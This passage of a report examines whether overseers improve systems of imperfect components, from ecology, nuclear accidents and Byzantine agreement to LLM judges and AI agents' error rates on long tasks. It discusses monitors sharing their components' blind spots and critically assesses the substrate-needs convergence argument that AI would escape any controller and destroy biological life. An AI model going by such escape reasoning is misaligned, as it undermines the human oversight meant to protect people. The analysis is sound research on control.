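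Goel and colleagues found a similar bias with free-text answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a large model from another family. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, graded with an answer key, the small model scored 41% and the large one 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, including models from other families, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The result is a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

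So it makes sense to choose a checker that differs from the thing it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from closely related models, and that strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a check by a model from another family. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the other model may simply have been the better reviewer.

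A meta-level controller that runs on the same model as the components it supervises will probably also share some of their blind spots, however much authority it has to stop them.

### Stable parts, unstable whole

The components discussed so far all make mistakes. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed that a system can go wrong even if every component corrects itself. His *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* dealt mainly with ecosystems, but the mathematics would also apply to any other system with many interacting parts.

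Imagine S species, each of which would return to its normal level after a disturbance if it were alone. Let x_i be how far species i is from that level. Then

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j b_ij x_j

The −x_i term pulls species i back to normal, and b_ij is the effect of species j on species i. Most pairs may have no direct effect on each other. The connectance C is the fraction of possible links that exist, and each existing link has a random strength with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

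The whole system is stable if every small disturbance dies away. Certain combinations of species rise and fall together, and the eigenvalues of the matrix of links give the rate at which the links amplify each combination. In a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill a disc around zero with a radius of σ√(SC). Each species' pull towards normal subtracts 1 from all of them. So the system is almost surely stable if

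σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. The square root appears because each species feels pushes from about SC others. The pushes have random signs and partly cancel, so their combined strength grows more slowly than their number.

With 100 species and σ = 0.3, the system is stable at a connectance of 0.10, where 0.3 × √10 is about 0.95, and unstable at 0.15, where 0.3 × √15 is about 1.16. At the higher connectance, each species has about fifteen links instead of ten, but the links are no stronger and each species regulates itself as well as before. Testing the species one at a time would therefore show no difference between the two systems.

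Instability here means only that small disturbances grow. The system might then lose species, cycle, or settle at another level where it functions well, and the equation does not show which. In terms of the three outcomes, May's result shows that a system can leave the state its designers wanted, but not that it breaks down.

May's general claim also holds only under certain conditions, and *The stability of large random matrices and their products* constructs counterexamples to it. The more important objection is that real networks are not random. Real ecosystems combine many species with many links, which is hard to reconcile with May's criterion, as the ecologist Stefano Allesina notes. According to Dougoud et al. (2018), May himself thought the task was to find the "devious strategies" that keep natural systems stable.

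Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, found that predator-prey links stabilise a network, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. If a predator becomes more common, its prey becomes rarer, which then reduces the predator's numbers. If two species help each other, a rise in one raises the other, which raises the first again.

Allesina's *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities* extends May's result to links that are correlated in this way. If r is the correlation between the effect of one species on another and the effect in return, and the average effect is still zero, the condition becomes

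σ√(SC)(1 + r) < 1

If every linked pair is a predator and its prey, and the link strengths follow a bell curve, then r is about −0.64 and the network of 100 species stays stable up to a connectance of about 0.84 instead of 0.11. With an even mixture of competition and mutual benefit, r is +0.64 and the limit falls to about 0.04. Systems with the same number of components and the same typical link strength can therefore be robust or fragile, depending on how the links pair up.

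This correction is built in, since no species supervises the others. But ecosystems have had much longer than a new piece of software to lose the arrangements that didn't work. May's criterion is at most an analogy for software, which doesn't follow his equation. Still, it suggests one reason why bug fixes in Carlini's compiler began to break other features as the program grew: each fix was reasonable on its own, but there was more for it to disturb.

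### Accidents in well-run systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about industry in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved several faults that the plant could have coped with individually. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed, which blocked their water. A relief valve opened as intended to lower the pressure in the reactor but then stuck open, while a light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

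Perrow thought that two features make such accidents inevitable. In a system with complex interactions, components affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because they result from how the system is built, although they may be rare. Safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one adds components and new ways for them to interact.

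Perrow also saw a dilemma for anyone who wants to put a controller in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control so that everybody responds at once and in the same way, but complex interactions require decentralised control because only the people close to a problem can understand it in time. He doubted that any organisation could do both.

A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to avoid such failures. On American aircraft carriers, planes land within moments of each other on a crowded deck, and much of the crew is young and soon moves on. Yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers credited constant training, people who checked one another's work, and authority that shifted to whoever had the relevant knowledge. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the most junior sailor on deck had the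 authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. In this report's terms, meta-level control was spread among the components instead of sitting above them.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared these two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory because the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no accidental war had occurred. Sagan found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. His alarm set off the wrong one at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons and prepared to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

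In another of his cases, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a monitor. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base had really been attacked. In 1968 a fire broke out on the bomber, and it crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the base, headquarters would have lost the radar and the bomber together, as it would have expected in a Soviet attack.

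Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can cite the same near miss, which shows both how close the system came to disaster and that something stopped it. I think neither theory yields an accident rate that anyone could check, and a few decades without an accidental nuclear war are compatible with both.

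Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, observed in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain faults and normally run in spite of them, because they have redundancy and because people keep working around the problems. An accident investigator will therefore always find faults, many of which were also there the day before, when nothing happened. This is a reason for caution about all such histories, because a list of faults does not explain an accident unless we also know how often the same combination does no harm. Accident reports don't usually include that information.

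### A missing overseer or a bad design?

Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with the 27 programs, later developed a theory of accidents in which safety is a problem of control. She argues that engineers should ask which limits on the system's behaviour would have prevented an accident and why nothing enforced them, rather than treat the accident as a chain of broken components.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander was to fire its engines during the descent and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs high above the surface could jolt the sensors and produce a brief false signal. The investigators thought the software had most likely stored this signal, treated it as a landing while the craft was still about 40 metres up, and shut down the engines. The sensors had behaved as engineers knew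 they might, and the software had met its requirements, but nobody had told the programmers to ignore a signal from the unfolding legs.

Leveson's "control" is wider than meta-level control. It includes managers, regulators and operators, but also a physical barrier or a line of code. A controller on board could have compared the touchdown signal with the radar, detected that the lander was still in the air, and kept the engines on. A much simpler fix, an instruction to clear the stored signal after the legs had unfolded, would also have worked. By her account the lander lacked a control, which could have been either of these.

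The other cases are also mixed on whether oversight helps. Three Mile Island had overseers who, misled by their instruments, made things worse. The bomber that crashed at Thule was itself part of the oversight. May's network doesn't need a controller to be stable, only fewer, weaker or better-paired links. A supervisor could have caught the missing 180 degrees in the work of Knight and Leveson's students, but only if the supervisor knew the geometry better than they did.

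A fixed rule is usually the better remedy for a failure that somebody has foreseen. The argument for a controller is stronger when nobody has foreseen the failure, because a controller may detect a problem that no rule covers. But a controller relies on assumptions about how the system behaves, and in an unforeseen failure those assumptions are likely to be wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, experienced operators were trying to follow their training, which had taught them to worry about too much water.

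## Can a system stay on course without an overseer?

The case for an overseer, meaning a meta-level controller, is clearest where the only decision is whether to go on computing. A chess program could examine positions for hours, but its clock is running, and at some point more search costs more than it is likely to gain. Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, treats this as a decision like any other. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory in the late 1980s. They counted each computation as an action, with the value

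value of computing = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

The program should continue as long as some computation has a positive value. Suppose it has already found an acceptable option, and one more computation has a 20% chance of finding an option worth 4 units more. The expected improvement is 0.8 units. The program should continue if running the computation reduces the payoff by 0.5 units, which makes the computation's value 0.3, but stop and act if the reduction is 1 unit, which makes the value −0.2.

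A computation has value only if it might change the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation*, a 2026 paper on programs that plan by simulating possible futures, applies this principle to each simulation, which normally matters only if it affects the move the program chooses.

The theory worked well in an early test. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program for the board game Othello that chose which positions to examine in this way. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, and examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

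But finding the best sequence of computations usually takes far too much computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a moderate amount of metareasoning can still work better than none or than trying to do it perfectly. The usual shortcut is to assume that only the next computation matters, though Russell and Wefald showed that this is not true in general. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) had a program learn a compromise from experience, using the fact that a computation's true value is at least as high as the estimate this shortcut gives.

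### A fixed schedule or a monitor

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return an answer, which improves the longer it runs. For example, a route planner may find a passable route at once and then keep shortening it. The system can set the running time in advance, or monitor progress and decide when to stop.

*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) works out what monitoring gains. In the simplest version of its framework, an answer's usefulness is the value of its quality minus a penalty for the time it took. In an invented example, each minute subtracts 1.5 units. The algorithm reaches a quality of 10 within a minute on the easy half of the problems. On the hard half, quality is 2 after one minute, still 2 after two, and 10 after three.

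| Policy | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop after 1 minute | 8.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Always run for 3 minutes | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Check after 1 minute, considering all later minutes | 8.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Check after 1 minute, considering only the next minute | 8.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A good monitor beats the best fixed schedule by 1.5 units, so it is worth having if checking uses up less than that gain. The short-sighted monitor does worse than the fixed schedule because, on a hard problem, it calculates that the next minute will bring no improvement and stops just before the improvement comes.

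Hansen and Zilberstein proved that looking one step ahead is good enough if the check takes negligible time and if computing, once it stops being worthwhile, never becomes worthwhile again. For other cases they work backwards from the last possible moment. If U(q, t) is the usefulness of stopping at time t with an answer of quality q, the value of being in that position is

V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), expected V one step later }

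The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing. Designers can compute the better choice for every q and t in advance, so the monitor only has to look it up. If each check uses resources, designers can also use the same method to plan when the monitor should make the next one.

The table of choices depends on statistics about how the algorithm usually performs. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein write in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that gathering these statistics often means solving more than a thousand problems to the end, and doing so again whenever somebody changes the algorithm. Their monitor instead fits a curve to the progress on the current problem. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities), their far-sighted monitor lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the achievable usefulness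 on average, while the version that considered only the next step lost between 14% and 37%. Both did better than their counterparts that used precompiled statistics.

These overseers can only stop the algorithm or let it run, and their designers have specified exactly what quality and time are worth. Even in this narrow job, an overseer may be unable to measure what it needs. The natural measure of a tour's quality is how close it comes to the shortest one, whose length is unknown until the problem is solved.

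### What a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, set a lower limit on what any controller needs. Suppose a system faces D different disturbances and its controller has R different responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring only one disturbance to a given outcome, so R responses can bring at most R disturbances to it. The number of different outcomes is therefore at least

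D / R

With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, at least four different outcomes will occur. Holding the system to one outcome would take twelve responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a supervisor that can only approve or reject has too few responses if the components can fail in dozens of ways that each need a different repair. But the law does not require a supervisor. Twelve components that each have a different response provide as much variety as one controller with twelve responses, if each acts at the right time. A barrier can also block many kinds of disturbance before anything has to respond to them. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which protects against both bites and blows.

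*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows that a fully successful regulator can be reduced to a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. This rule is the "model" in the title, although the theorem is often taken as proof that a controller needs a detailed internal picture of what it controls. In the paper, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, and the regulator succeeds if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. If it sometimes gave different responses to the same state, with different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring one of those responses. So in a fully successful regulator, any variation in the response to a given state makes no difference to the outcome and can be removed, leaving one response for each state.

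The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complicated, and a successful regulator may be. The theorem's "model" is also just a rule that assigns responses to states, and it need not predict anything. A regulator counts as good if it makes outcomes predictable, even if they are bad, as with a boiler that always explodes. The 2025 paper defines a model differently and proves that every good regulator has one, but the model can be trivial.

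So neither result settles whether the control should be in one place.

### Robots without a planner

In the 1980s, robots usually built a map of their surroundings, planned a route with it, and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this was slow and fragile, and built robots with layered control systems instead. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. The next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors and ran all the time, and a higher layer could override a lower one by replacing its signals. If a higher layer failed, the robot became less purposeful but still avoided obstacles.

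Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans from people's offices. One part of Herbert drove it up to a can but sent no signal to the arm, which started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between them, and once they had closed, the arm drew back. So if somebody handed Herbert a can, it would carry on as though it had found the can itself. A robot following a plan might have had to work out why it was already holding a can.

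Herbert's higher layers overrode lower ones through fixed wiring, without examining how well they were working, so the robot had built-in correction but no meta-level control. Brooks's method uses the state of the world as its record of the task, such as whether the can is between the robot's fingers. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected that much of what people do depends on things they cannot currently sense, such as an appointment next week. Herbert's reflexes also didn't check whether the owner had finished with the can.

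### Recovering from any state

In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked whether machines that can read only their neighbours' states could recover from any disorder. His simplest solution, here with four machines, lets them share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer.

Machines A, B, C and D form a ring, and each stores a number from 0 to 3. B, C and D each copy the number of the machine before them if it differs from their own. A adds one to its number if it equals D's, going back to 0 after 3. A machine has its turn at the printer whenever its rule requires it to change its number. If all four numbers are 0, only A has a turn. A then changes its number to 1, and the turn passes to B, then C, then D, and then back to A.

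Suppose a power surge scrambles the numbers, so that several machines have a turn at once. B, C and D hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers is missing from them. They only copy, so a missing number can come only from A, and A keeps counting until it reaches one. A then waits until D has the same number, which can reach D only through B and C. When it arrives, all four machines hold the same number, only A has a turn, and the ring is back in order. This works from every starting state, and no machine ever detects the disorder or the recovery.

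Dijkstra called such systems self-stabilising. They are guaranteed to recover only once the faults stop, whereas Gács's automata keep correcting errors as new ones occur. Until the ring recovers, two machines may print over each other. Recovery also requires every machine to keep following its rule. If C breaks down for good, the turn never gets past it, much as Cursor's agents held up the others when they failed to release their claims.

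### Agreement when some components mislead others

A component that fails in the worst way may send different messages to different neighbours. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this in the early 1980s as a problem about Byzantine generals. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the officers, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

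With three officers and one traitor, this is impossible if the messages are unsigned. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the first has to attack, because the commander is loyal. But the first lieutenant would get the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had given the lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant would still attack, and the second, by the same reasoning, would retreat.

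A fourth officer solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, at least two of the three versions each loyal lieutenant has are true. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

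In general, tolerating f arbitrarily faulty components takes at least

3f + 1

components in all, or four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. A simple vote needs only 2f + 1, but it also needs a voter that everybody can trust. The other f components are the price of doing without one. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, because a commander who signs contradictory orders exposes himself.

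The generals are sure to agree, but they may agree on a bad order. The guarantee also depends on f, the number of faulty components. Sixteen agents could tolerate five that failed in any way, but if they all run on the same model and it misreads the task, all sixteen may be faulty.

### Command that moves

Control can also be central at every moment but move from one part of a system to another. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch suggested in 1957 that the brain works this way. In *The Stability of Biological Systems* he described the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem that receives information from nearly every part of the body and from the rest of the brain. Whenever some part of the network has enough crucial information, it commits the muscles to action, so command passes from one part to another. McCulloch called this a "redundancy of potential command".

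The arrangement is attractive because no single part has to know everything, and losing one part need not leave the body without a commander. The aircraft carrier crews that the Berkeley group studied did something similar when they passed authority to whoever understood the problem. But McCulloch gave the idea only a paragraph, offered no experimental evidence, and did not explain what happens if two parts both have enough information but it supports different actions. Such a system needs some rule for settling these conflicts.

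More surprisingly, the same paper shows that a system can tolerate an error shared by all its components if the error affects them in ways that offset one another. Von Neumann used to ask how he could still think and walk after three glasses of whisky, which was enough to change the threshold at which his neurons fired. McCulloch found small circuits of idealised neurons that give the same output even if every threshold shifts in the same direction. Each neuron then computes something different, but the changes cancel out. About one in sixteen randomly chosen three-neuron circuits had this property. Copies of a single component can't offset a shared error, because it changes them all in the same way.

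### Who oversees the overseer?

An overseer is itself an imperfect component, so the argument for having one seems to be an argument for having another above it. Philosophers call this a regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, she could choose a method for deciding, and before that a way of choosing methods, and so on. Some theorists have tried to define the limit of this infinite series and prove that it has a solution. Thorstad objects that each level takes much more thought than the last and soon adds very little, so the limit hardly resembles a problem that anyone with limited time faces.

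A simple calculation shows how quickly extra levels can stop helping. Suppose components err with probability e, and an overseer catches and corrects a fraction c of their errors but also spoils a fraction w of their correct results. The error rate afterwards is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

In a hypothetical system, 1% of outputs are wrong (e), and an overseer corrects 90% of those errors (c) but makes 0.5% of the correct outputs wrong (w). One overseer lowers the error rate to about 0.60%. A second overseer of the same kind, with independent errors, lowers it to 0.56%, and adding more could not bring it below 0.55%. The last overseer introduces nearly all the remaining errors, just as the last voter introduced most of the errors in von Neumann's circuits.

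An overseer makes a system worse if it spoils more results than it repairs. If the components err 10% of the time, it can spoil up to 10% of the correct results before it does net harm, but if they err 1% of the time, the limit is only about 0.9%. The more reliable the components are, the more accurate an overseer has to be to improve the system.

The overseer can't intervene less, either, because then it would miss more errors. Thorstad illustrates this trade-off with a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A mind that checked every quick answer would avoid this mistake but waste a lot of effort checking answers that were right. An overseer that occasionally misses an error therefore isn't necessarily badly designed.

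Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian proposed a way out of the regress. Designers don't choose an AI's individual actions or computations. They choose its program, and so, Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the program is what a standard of rationality should judge. Let L be the set of all programs that a given machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be how well program l does on that machine in environment E. The best program is

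l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine, taking computing time into account. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long.

This removes the regress because the comparison already includes every possible arrangement of overseers. A program with one level of monitoring is compared with programs that have none or five, and the time each spends on monitoring counts against it. Whether a system should have an overseer then depends on the particular machine and its work. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their method with an automated mail-sorting facility, where they calculate the best program in advance. Similarly, Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor needs no monitor of its own, because its designers have done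 the difficult reasoning beforehand.

But somebody still has to find the best program, and that is usually harder than running it. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, where the problem can be solved. The definition also takes the environment E and the measure of success as given. A program that is optimal for one environment may do badly in another, and if the measure leaves out something people care about, the best program will leave it out too.

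### Could any controller be enough?

Supporters of the substrate-needs convergence argument think no controller could ever be good enough for sufficiently advanced AI. They hold that such an AI would eventually destroy all biological life, even if it started with good goals and worked hard to keep them.

The argument starts from the fact that an advanced AI would have many components, which would learn different things in different places and affect one another. No controller could predict all the results, because a complete model of the world would have to include the controller itself. Some unpredicted changes would help the components that carried them to persist and spread. Evolution would favour those changes, particularly any that produced more of the hardware, energy and conditions that machines need, which differ from what living things need. The controller would have to suppress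 every dangerous variant, because control would fail if even one spread. The argument depends on the premise that holding off this evolutionary pressure always takes more control than any system can have.

Nobody has proved that premise. It compares two quantities, and its supporters give no way to measure either. Ashby's law doesn't supply a proof, because it sets no limit on the variety of a controller's responses, which can grow along with the disturbances. A controller also doesn't have to predict everything. Dijkstra's ring, for example, recovers from every possible disorder of its numbers without predicting any of them.

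Animals offer a partial test, because their cells also mutate, compete and sometimes multiply into cancers that harm the body. An elephant has many times more cells than a person, so it has more that could become cancerous, yet elephants seem to die of cancer less often than people do. Control over this kind of evolution can therefore grow with the number of components. Someone who expects such systems to fail could reply that a body only has to control its cells for one lifetime, and that cancer does kill many animals.

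Whether a controller eventually fails depends largely on whether its risk of failure stays fixed or keeps falling. To use invented numbers, a controller with a fixed 0.1% chance of failing irreversibly each year will more likely than not have failed after about 700 years, and is certain to fail in the end. But if that chance starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the controller has about an 82% chance of never failing. Supporters of the view that failure is inevitable would need to show that the risk cannot keep falling, and a general appeal to evolution doesn't show that.

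Their argument about what controllers ignore is stronger. Aircraft engineers have been very successful at preventing crashes, but have put much less effort into controlling aviation's effects on the rest of society, which is a harder problem and usually not theirs to solve. An AI's controller could likewise keep every component working towards its assigned goal and have no information about harm outside that goal. This is a reason to expect some competent misdirection, but it is far from proof that control is impossible.

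### When local correction is enough

Brooks's robots, Dijkstra's ring and the Byzantine generals all work because someone specified the goal in advance. Dijkstra defined good order as one machine taking a turn at a time, and Connell arranged Herbert's reflexes so that the robot would collect cans.

Each component's immediate surroundings also signal an error or what to do next. B needs only A's number, and Herbert's fingers need only a broken beam. But in Demski and Garrabrant's house, the subsystem that builds the stairs can detect a loose step but not that the stairs take up half the kitchen, and that mistake stays if no other component can detect it.

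Finally, each of these systems works only if its faults are limited. The ring's faults must stop, traitors must make up less than a third of the generals, and Herbert's lowest layer must keep working when a higher one fails. Carlini's agents had tests as their goal, and a failing test was a good local signal, but nothing guaranteed that a misunderstanding would affect only a few of them.

An overseer needs these conditions too. It can't pursue a goal that nobody has given it or respond to errors that leave no trace, and if it shares the components' blind spots, it will make their mistakes. Its advantage is that it can compare information from different components. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, nothing compared the brief with the tickets.

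## Do errors build up when an AI works through a long task?

An AI agent on its own also works through a chain of imperfect steps. Each step, such as writing a line of code or choosing a file to open, depends on earlier ones, so one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this dooms the kind of language model that agents run on.

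These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, as in any chain without correction, so a long enough answer is almost sure to be wrong. The Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduce posts in which LeCun added that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem. He was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

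The algebra is correct, but it describes a real system only if errors are independent and the system never recovers from them (*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, 2026). Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The assumption about recovery is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of e. A token leaves the set of correct answers only if nothing written after it can make the answer right. If a model writes a wrong number and corrects it two lines later, the answer may still be right, so the mistake was not fatal. e must therefore be the rate of fatal mistakes, which may be far lower than the rate of visible ones and may vary from token to token.

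### A half-life for AI agents

Researchers can test whether agents' success really falls off exponentially. The main data come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need to do them. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This chance is the hazard rate. If h is the agent's time horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

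S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

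METR's estimates of 80% horizons are lower than this formula, which assumes a constant hazard, predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts 19 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. But in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour, while the formula predicts 4.7 hours. If the ratio between the two horizons were the same for the 27-hour model, its 80% horizon would be about two hours.

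These estimates are noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

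S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard appears to fall as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. For a horizon of 27 hours, the two formulas give:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
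| Longest task with 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Longest task with 50% success | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Success on a 54-hour task | 25% | 35% |

Neither column is a safe guide to task lengths at high success rates. METR uses another curve that fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons twenty times longer. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

OpenAI's figures from its own research also show success falling more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates agents' success rate in October at 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks take twice as long, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 0.46², or 21%.

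The same figures are a reason for caution about the 27-hour horizon, since OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real research. For example, a computer can score every task, and very few tasks are "punishing", so an agent can usually make a mistake without ruining the task and has a chance to recover.

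### What recovery changes

Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, and that the agent at once repairs a fraction r of its mistakes. The chance that n steps all end well is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 95% of those errors, only 0.05% of steps leave a lasting error. A 1,000-step task then succeeds about 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% without repairs. The success rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, so a 10,000-step task succeeds only about 0.7% of the time.

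An agent doesn't have to fix a mistake at once, though. A programmer often finds a bug hours after writing it, when a test fails. In another invented example, the agent again errs on 1% of its steps, but at every step it has a 10% chance of fixing each outstanding mistake. A mistake then lasts about ten steps on average, so the work contains an average of 0.1 mistakes at any moment. It is free of mistakes about 90% of the time, whether the agent has taken 1,000 steps or a million. Errors level off instead of building up, much as they did in von Neumann's circuits.

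An agent can repair a mistake only if it can notice and undo it. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it later, and a misread instruction may go unnoticed because it never causes a test to fail. Long tasks are therefore most dangerous where the agent can make a few mistakes of this kind, even if it repairs nearly all the others.

The first formula also shows why a longer horizon reveals little about its cause. The number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to one half is about

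0.69 / (e(1 − r))

An agent can complete twenty times as many steps as one that repairs nothing if it makes one twentieth as many mistakes, or if it makes just as many but repairs 95% of them.

### Fewer mistakes or more repairs?

Ord originally took the constant hazard as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A constant hazard would then predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. Hamilton's k is about 0.37 for people, lower than for AI agents. As models improved, their hazard fell at every stage of a task but k stayed much the same, which might mean that agents now make fewer mistakes but haven't learned to recover from them as people do.

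But a falling hazard in this kind of data may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the hazard is constant within every task. If half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, average success on two-hour tasks is 56%. From that figure, a single constant hazard would predict 31% at four hours and 10% at eight. The actual averages are 41% and 29%, because by then nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, for mixtures of people as well as tasks.

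Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted could come from tasks in which the hazard rises, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same sort would therefore not show whether the hazard rises.

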